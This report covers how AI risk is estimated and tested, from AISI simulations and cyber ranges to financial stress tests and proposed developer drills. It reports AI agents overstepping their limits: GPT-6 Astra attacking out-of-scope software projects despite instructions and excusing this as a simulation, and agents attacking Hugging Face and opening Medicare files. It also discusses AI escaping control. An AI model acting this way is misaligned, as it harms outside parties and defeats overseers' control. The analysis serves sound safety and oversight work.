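The electricity company's security team could measure how often it broke into the control system, but the company had to ask experts how often real attackers would try. Similarly, AI researchers can run an AI system many times in a chosen set-up and measure how often it does something harmful, but those runs cannot show how often that situation will arise in real use or how often it will end in catastrophe.

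Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 30% of test runs, and one in 1,000 cases of misbehaviour would cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes also depends on how often customers put the agent in the tested situation, which the test doesn't measure. It is 0.03 a year if they do so 100 times a year, and three a year if they do so 10,000 times.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. It gave the model a hard cybersecurity challenge in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model went beyond its instructions and attacked a simulated outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

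The 29.2% is an average over situations that the researchers expected to encourage attacks. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on what was likely to produce the behaviour, and ran each one five times. They also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so the released product should attack less often. However, some runs ended while the model was still attempting an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

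Small changes to the set-up greatly affected how often Astra attacked. In the ten scenarios where it had attacked most often in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Souly and colleagues could not tell how much this explained the increase in attacks over older models.

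OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of these tests, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about 0.06%, and Sol received 73.

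Both rankings can be right, because the tests used different tasks. Astra would cause less trouble than Sol only if fewer than about 1 in 320 real tasks resembled AISI's scenarios, a share that neither test measured. This estimate assumes that both sets of results carry over to real use, that Sol's flags came from the same number of tasks, and that a flag is as serious as an attack.

### Breaking into a simulated network

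AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one range, The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step intrusion, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

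Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

Twelve successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the true success rate were below 78%. The success rate in this set-up is therefore clearly high, but the rate against a real company is much less certain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority, cautioned that the result did not show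 a model could evade a capable security team. But it also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Whether an attack fails also depends on the test set-up. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, describes a September evaluation that found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By December, AISI had reported that the same model could compromise a hardened network. The results do not conflict, because the targets were different, but it would have been overconfident to treat the September result as the limit of the model's abilities.

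### Novices in a biology laboratory

To estimate misuse, researchers need to know what people can do with AI that they could not do without it. A randomised trial measured this with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. The rough 95% range for AI's effect is from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. It is still useful evidence against a very large effect from those models. It cannot show how much newer models would help, and it covered only laboratory work, which is one part of an attack.

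### How a risk model combines the evidence

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, have tried to link AI test results to the harm that the tested capabilities might cause. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. They drew on probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers in industries such as nuclear power use to calculate how a chain of failures could lead to an accident.

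Their method has six steps. Analysts choose the scenarios, then break each one into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They use past incidents and expert review to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. Next, they choose a measure of AI capability. The SaferAI team used scores on two sets of 40 hacking tasks, one of puzzles and the other of real software flaws.

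Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and combines the values to produce a range for the annual harm.

Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, discussed their differences and revised their answers. The team also used language models to simulate experts for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of AI's effect on the number of attacks and the damage were often lower.

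In the models, AI available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The team had chosen only scenarios where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, which weakens this evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Tests of an AI model cannot directly measure any of these. The hacking tasks also don't cover social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which some of the scenarios depend on.

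### How uncertainty multiplies

Moderate disagreements about each factor can combine into a very large disagreement about the overall estimate, as in an event tree. In this invented example, criminals who try to use an AI model for a catastrophic attack succeed only if they get past the model's safeguards and then carry out the attack.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 10 |
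| Chance that the safeguards fail | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of success if they fail | 0.1% | 1% |
| Catastrophes per year | 0.001% | 1% |

Each estimate varies by a factor of ten, but the result varies by a factor of 1,000, from one catastrophe in 100,000 years to one in 100 years.

A computer simulation usually gives a narrower range, because all three factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. If each factor is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across its tenfold range, and the factors are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 0.005% and 0.2%, with an average of 0.06%. But the factors may not be independent, because a more capable AI model could attract more criminals, get around safeguards and make attacks more likely to succeed. If the three factors rise and fall exactly together, the 90% range widens to between 0.0014% and 0.7%, and the average more than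 doubles to 0.14%.

Testing can settle a decision even if it narrows only one factor. Suppose an extra security measure is worth buying only if the annual rate is above 0.2%. The range in the table includes rates above and below that threshold. If tests show that the safeguards fail at most 1% of the time, the highest estimate falls to 0.1%, and the developer can reject the measure without resolving the other disagreements.

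About 300 independent tests without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of no more than 1%. But the tests need to imitate an attacker's whole campaign, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks and the EU code

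Frontier AI developers usually decide which safeguards they need without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve published policies used capability thresholds. A developer begins with a threat scenario, such as a novice making a known biological weapon, and identifies the capabilities a model would need to make it possible. If tests show that a model has reached that threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards.

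OpenAI's policy has two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity after the model found and exploited flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI could reach that conclusion without estimating how many criminals would try to do the same.

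Some thresholds refer to probability indirectly. One Google DeepMind threshold covers models that give attackers enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". It gives no number for the probability or size of this harm.

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier it has not reached. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. The code also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of each major risk, which can be verbal ratings instead of numbers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

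*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. If one developer takes "acceptable" to mean a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and another takes it to mean 0.001%, they can make the same promise but need very different safeguards.

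Some of the same researchers built the SaferAI risk models, so their criteria favour a quantitative approach. But a developer could also make its promise checkable without giving a probability, for example by stating how many expert testers must try and fail to bypass a safeguard before a model's release.

### Looking for hazards without probabilities

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies had made almost no commitment to look for risks they had not already identified. Thresholds only cover hazards that someone has listed. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries. Analysts use it to look for ways people and machines could interact dangerously, even if each part works as designed.

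Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and how. For each control, they ask how using it, or failing to use it, could be dangerous. Finally, they look for possible causes.

One control in Mylius's example is a team's ability to shut down an AI agent that is leaking secret code. The team might not shut it down, might do so when nothing is wrong, might act too late, or might leave the agent off for too long. The team could act too late because an alert went to someone who was off duty. The developer could fix that problem without knowing how likely the agent is to leak code.

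STPA assumes the worst surrounding conditions, so it doesn't show which of these failures is most likely. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of online services. His own AI analysis demonstrates the method on a hypothetical system, so it doesn't establish how many hazards the method would find at a real developer.

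### Misuse has a longer record than loss of control

Analysts can base estimates of AI misuse on the attacks people already carry out. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. If AI doubled the number of attempts and made each one 50% more likely to succeed, there would be about 240 a year, provided nothing else changed. Experts may dispute both assumptions but still use the same baseline of 80 attacks.

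The NCSC's experience so far supports using that record. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. But the record is much less useful for catastrophes, which are rare, and for attacks that only AI makes possible.

Loss of control has no comparable baseline. There have been some incidents. For example, AISI reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its tests. But most of those actions came from one model working on one challenge, so they give little idea of how often other models would act this way in ordinary use, or how often people would fail to stop them.

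A developer can count the tasks it gives its own agents, while the equivalent number for criminals is hard to obtain. If a developer gives its agents a million tasks a year, it would need about three million realistic, independent tests without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of an average of less than one catastrophe a year. OpenAI's 54,218 tasks are far too few to support such a claim.

Even three million tests might not be enough, because the model might behave differently in real use, and a flaw that appears only in one rare situation could affect every copy at once. The developer can learn more about its defences by assuming that a model tries to escape control and testing whether staff would notice and stop it. This would give a conditional probability, as in the electricity company's break-in tests, but would not estimate how often a model would try to escape.

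### Are the numbers worth publishing?

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates help experts pinpoint where they disagree. If one analyst puts a risk at 0.03% a year and another at 0.3%, and they differ only on whether the safeguards fail 1% or 10% of the time, testers can investigate the failure rate. Numerical estimates can also show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, which a capability threshold cannot.

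*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that cyberattackers adapt to defences as terrorists do, so risk models based on past data quickly become obsolete. AI models also change much faster than most terrorist groups. An estimate of the chance of solving Zero Energy would have been near zero if based on GPT-5.6 Sol and close to 100% if based on GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget, the NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which would include SaferAI's estimates from December 2025.

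SaferAI's method partly allows for this. Because it links each risk factor to scores on hacking tasks, analysts can update the estimate when a new model scores higher. They can no longer do so once models solve every task, because a better model would get the same score. The links can also become outdated, for instance if defenders start using AI to repair software faster.

Capability thresholds need updating too. If a model reaches a developer's highest tier, the EU code requires the developer to define another. But a developer can recognise that a model has crossed a threshold without revising its estimates of how many attackers there are or how much damage they would do.

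Anyone who publishes a probability should state which model and safeguards it covers and when they were tested, so that analysts can update the parts that have changed. A new model needs new capability tests, but an estimate of the damage from a week-long blackout may remain usable for years.

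## Testing AI developers and users against prescribed severe scenarios

A capability test can show that an AI model could break into a company's network, but not how quickly anyone would notice or what they would do next. A prescribed scenario can test both. British banks and insurers are the furthest ahead in this kind of testing because their regulators already ran operational stress tests and could add AI to them. The companies that develop the models have no comparable test.

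### Parliament's request and the Bank of England's reply

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised the UK's financial regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. More than 75% of British financial firms were already using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026). The committee's MPs, who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The regulators could refuse, because the committee cannot impose legal obligations, according to the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services*.

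In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the "wait-and-see" description. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate AI test. The Bank was studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, so that its existing stress tests would cover a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

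An operational test can show whether a bank could restart payments after an attack, but the MPs had asked about market shocks. If ten funds use similar AI agents to trade, the agents might all sell at once and make a small fall in prices much larger, even if every computer is working properly. Breeden said the Bank was developing simulations of this herding with its international counterparts.

An AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs, had already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, so firms did not have to wait for the Bank to design a cyber scenario. A firm can test itself against these scenarios using the impact tolerances it has set.

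Many banks have done little testing of this kind. KPMG (2026) reported that more than nine in ten banking executives thought their bank could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but about half said their bank had run only one scenario test, and more than a quarter said it had run none. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 15% were confident even though their bank had run no tests. KPMG has a commercial interest in finding such gaps.

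The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the Bank's work but criticised the Treasury for "apparent inertia", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Treasury can designate a major supplier of cloud computing or AI as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators oversee the supplier's services to the sector. The Treasury had designated none when Breeden replied, but a minister told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026.

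### The 2027 test and the December exercise

In October 2026, the Bank of England was considering whether to test AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In its Financial Stability Report of 26 November, the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational stress test would include a frontier AI scenario. Business Quarter reports that the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability.

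The Bank of England describes these operational tests as exploratory. It invites the most important firms to volunteer in rotation, and a poor result does not automatically lead to a capital requirement. It also brings in organisations it does not regulate to observe and advise, so an AI developer could help with the 2027 test without having to take it.

The Bank will have to decide what "frontier AI" does in the scenario, because a bank that handles one kind of AI threat well could handle another badly. Regulators worry about hackers and hostile states using advanced models, but also about AI agents that get around safeguards and act unexpectedly, according to Cyprus Mail. A bank facing hackers has to shut them out, but if the problem is its own agent, it may have to switch off a tool that its staff depend on and find out whether they can still do the work by hand.

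AI also gives firms less time to react. The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said in a joint statement that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) adds that a firm may have to take systems offline to contain an AI-enabled cyber attack, which could itself push a service beyond its impact tolerance.

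Suppose a bank that can tolerate a payments outage of up to 24 hours sees signs of an attack. It can disconnect the service immediately or first spend an hour confirming the attack. The invented figures show how long customers would be without payments.

| Decision | If it is a false alarm | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect at once | 6 hours | 20 hours |
| Wait for confirmation | None | 50 hours |

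Disconnecting at once keeps the bank within its tolerance in both cases. It also shortens the average outage if the chance of a real attack is above about 17%. A scenario test can supply the hours in the table, and past alarms can help the bank estimate how often such signs turn out to be real. Staff can then agree in advance who may disconnect the service and on what evidence.

In their draft guidance of November 2026, the regulators also expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems without relying on backups that attackers may have compromised, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. The 2027 test could check this with a scenario in which the backups are unusable.

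The exercise that the authorities planned for December 2026 involves several frontier AI incidents at once. Simultaneous incidents are harder to handle than a single one because responding to them requires the same people. For example, if five banks all plan to call in the same recovery company, and it can help only two clients at a time, three of the plans will fail when all five banks need help at once, even though each plan would work if only one bank were affected.

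Another simulation, in November, had revealed similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis* quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as saying that many plans "carefully designed in isolation fell apart when put into practice". Some firms could not be confident that their essential services would survive, partly because they relied on suppliers they had not properly tested. A growing number of firms have AI developers among those suppliers.

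### What developers have to rehearse

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said that an internal advisory group would call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could practise responding to fast-moving emergencies. The framework did not commit OpenAI to publishing the results, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the drills took place. They cannot tell from the incidents of 2026 either, because a company can hold drills and still respond slowly.

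Other exercises have brought companies and governments together. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through their responses to AI security incidents. It used the lessons to write a guide to sharing information. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. These deal more directly with loss of control because some participants play the AI systems.

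A tabletop exercise can show that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but it is a poor way to measure response speed, because a participant can say "we would revoke the agent's access" without having to find the right person in the middle of the night. Proposals for AI emergency planning, such as Mengesha and colleagues', therefore need drills as well as discussions, to measure how long it takes to contain a deployed AI system.

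Current laws focus on planning and reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but not to rehearse the response. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must write risk scenarios to analyse how a model could cause harm. They do not have to run a timed exercise based on those scenarios.

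Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a scenario test, although an auditor could ask a company to run one.

Britain's rules for critical third parties require designated suppliers to test their services against severe but plausible disruptions. An AI developer designated by the Treasury would have to show that it could keep serving banks through such a disruption. But the rules concern the reliability of those services, so a developer could pass while its agents were attacking a company outside the financial sector.

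Milliken and Seers report that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new models before and after their release. Tests after release could cover the developer's response as well as the model's behaviour.

### A worked test for a developer

Suppose a government testing body writes a scenario in which ten of a developer's AI agents are copying files from an outside company. The developer's engineers can check that the details are technically possible, but its managers have no say in how severe the scenario is. The scenario assumes that all preventive measures have failed, as the European Central Bank's 2024 cyber test did, and nobody has to explain how they failed.

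The testers set up a stand-in company with harmless files, then run a simple program that produces the same activity as the ten agents, without warning the staff on duty. A few senior people know about the drill and can stop it if something goes wrong. Using a program means the testers do not have to get a real model to misbehave, and the result does not depend on whether the model detects a test. But a real agent might hide its activity better, so the testers should vary how visible the program's activity is.

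Observers record four times, each with its own limit.

| Step | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the activity | 5 hours after it starts | 5 hours |
| Cut off the agents' access | 1 hour after detection | 3 hours |
| Tell the victim | 12 hours after detection | 10 hours |
| Tell the government | 24 hours after detection | 30 hours |

The developer detects the activity and warns the victim in time, but is too slow to cut off access and to tell the government. The delay in cutting off access can be translated into harm. If each of *N* agents copies *r* files an hour and it takes *T* hours to stop them, the number of files copied is:

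*H* = *N* × *r* × *T*

At 200 files an hour each, the ten agents copy 10 × 200 × 8 = 16,000 files in eight hours. If the testing body has set a limit of 12,000, the developer exceeds it by 4,000 and fails the test.

The regulator can use the same formula to set the consequence of failing the drill. With a response time of eight hours, the developer could run at most seven such agents within the limit, so the regulator could restrict it to that number until it passes another drill. If the developer learns to cut off access within an hour of detection, *T* falls to six hours and the developer can run all ten.

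To prevent another late report to the government, the regulator could require the developer to keep an official's emergency number, appoint someone who can call it at any hour, and repeat the drill within a month. Restricting the number of agents would not fix the reporting delay.

The testers should also run the drill at night and at weekends. If detection takes 14 hours on a Sunday, ten agents would copy 30,000 files even if the developer cut off access an hour later. The developer could pay for more staff or run only four agents when few people are watching. Passing one drill is weak evidence of reliability. Even a developer that meets its limits only 70% of the time has about a 17% chance of passing five drills in a row.

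A test for AI misuse would replace the agents with criminals who use the model through customer accounts. Suppose 100 accounts take part in an attack on hospitals, and the developer closes 60 of them. If every account contributes equally, the attack continues at 40% strength. The observers should therefore stop the clock when the developer has closed all the accounts, or enough of them to stop the attack, rather than when it closes the first.

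The testing body has to judge how many agents or accounts to include and how much harm is too much, and it should publish its reasons.

### The test applied to two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI would have failed the five-hour detection limit, and even a limit of a week. A faster way to cut off access would not have protected Hugging Face unless OpenAI had also detected the attack sooner.

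In an earlier incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files. Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 days, and reporting took another 10 to 40.

Detection therefore accounted for at least half of the delay. If OpenAI had called the government as soon as it found out, officials would still have learned of the incident at least six weeks late. Reporting also took longer than the 24 hours the drill allows. Because the government was both the victim and the authority responsible for responding, the late report delayed it in both roles.

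Legal deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents generally start when the developer discovers the incident. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. These laws may not cover the Medicare incident, but OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline whichever day in August it found out, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if it found out on or after 26 August.

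A reporting deadline that starts at discovery puts no pressure on a developer to detect incidents. A developer with poor monitoring could take 74 days to notice an incident, report it the same day and still comply fully. A drill can measure time from the first harmful action because the testers know when it happened.

These two cases don't show that developers usually take weeks to notice an incident. Quickly contained incidents may get less attention, and nobody can date the ones that remain unnoticed. Regular drills would give a fairer picture, since the testers would record the successes too.

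### No capital ratio and no rescue fund

AI tests lack the common unit that lets bank supervisors add up different losses. A pound of capital can absorb a loss on a mortgage or a credit card, so a supervisor can compare the total with a single ratio. In an AI test, a developer's ability to disconnect an agent quickly does not help a hospital restore its records. Counting copied files would also give a lunch menu the same weight as a patient's medical history.

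Developers therefore need a separate pass mark for each kind of harm. These marks would resemble the impact tolerances that banks set for their services more than a capital ratio. They would not give an overall safety score, but a regulator can require a repair without one. The limit of seven agents in the example is based on only one kind of harm, but it still gives the developer a strong reason to respond faster.

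AI tests also lack the public backstop that Judge considered critical to the 2009 bank test. A regulator might hesitate to fail an AI developer if hospitals and banks relied on its models and had no alternative.

The regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by starting with agents the developer uses internally. Restricting those agents would slow the developer's own work without interrupting anyone else's service. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack, which suggests a temporary restriction is feasible.

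For models that customers use, the closest substitute for a rescue fund is a tested way to switch to an older model or another supplier. The Bank of England's operational tests could check whether banks can make such a switch. But switching would not compensate the victims of an attack, so the developer might also need insurance or money set aside to pay them.

### Published scenarios and secret details

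A developer that knows the scenario in advance can prepare too narrowly for it. For instance, it might write an alarm that detects the testers' program but leave its general monitoring as weak as before. British regulators kept the details of their 2026 live insurance exercise from the firms taking part, and a testing body could do the same with the firms it tests.

The testing body could also prepare 20 scenarios and draw three at random for each test. A developer that had prepared for only ten would have about a 10.5% chance of being ready for all three. Developers would still have little reason to prepare for scenarios outside the set, so the testing body should replace some of the 20 every year.

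If tests are secret, the public cannot judge them, and a developer could claim to have passed a severe test when the scenario was trivial. But publishing everything about the tests might show criminals which activity the developer is slow to notice, and could reveal commercial secrets.

The testing body could publish the time limits before the drill. Afterwards, it could publish the number of drills, the results for each step and a general description of the scenario, leaving out the technical details until the developer has fixed the faults. For example, it could report that the developer took 30 hours to tell the government, which would help an attacker very little. If it found that the developer does not monitor the system at weekends, it should keep that finding confidential until someone does, because the information would help an attacker a great deal.

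### Harms too fast or permanent for a response

In the worked test, the agents copy files at a steady rate, so cutting the response from eight hours to six reduces the harm by a quarter. If an attack starts on one computer and the number affected doubles every hour, it reaches 256 computers after eight hours but only 64 after six, so responding two hours sooner prevents three-quarters of the harm.

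An attack can spread too fast for any realistic amount of practice to help staff respond in time. If the number of computers doubled every ten minutes, the attack would reach 4,096 in two hours, three hours before the developer in the example noticed anything.

A prescribed scenario is still useful in such a case, but it should test automatic limits instead of the staff's response. The testers could assume that an agent tries to send files to an outside computer, then check whether the system blocks or delays the transfer without human help. The developer's staff, like the guards at a nuclear site, can stop an intruder only if something slows it down. If the system delayed all large transfers by six hours, a developer that takes five hours to detect the activity and one hour to cut off access would stop the files just in time.

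Some harms cannot be undone, however quickly a developer responds. A patient whose medical history has leaked can watch for fraud but cannot make the information private again. A fast warning reduces the harm that follows, so it is worth timing, but a quick apology should not earn the developer credit for preventing the leak.

A developer also cannot cut off access to a model once it is running on computers the developer does not control. This can happen if someone steals the model, if an AI system copies itself elsewhere, or if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. A deadline for cutting off access would be meaningless in these cases. The developer can still warn people and share what it knows about the model, and a drill can test whether it does.

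At that point, governments have to find the computers, persuade or compel their owners to disconnect them, and protect likely targets. The computers may be in several countries. A scenario for this stage should therefore begin with the developer's call to the government, and testers should time the officials' response, including how long they take to reach someone abroad who has the power to act.
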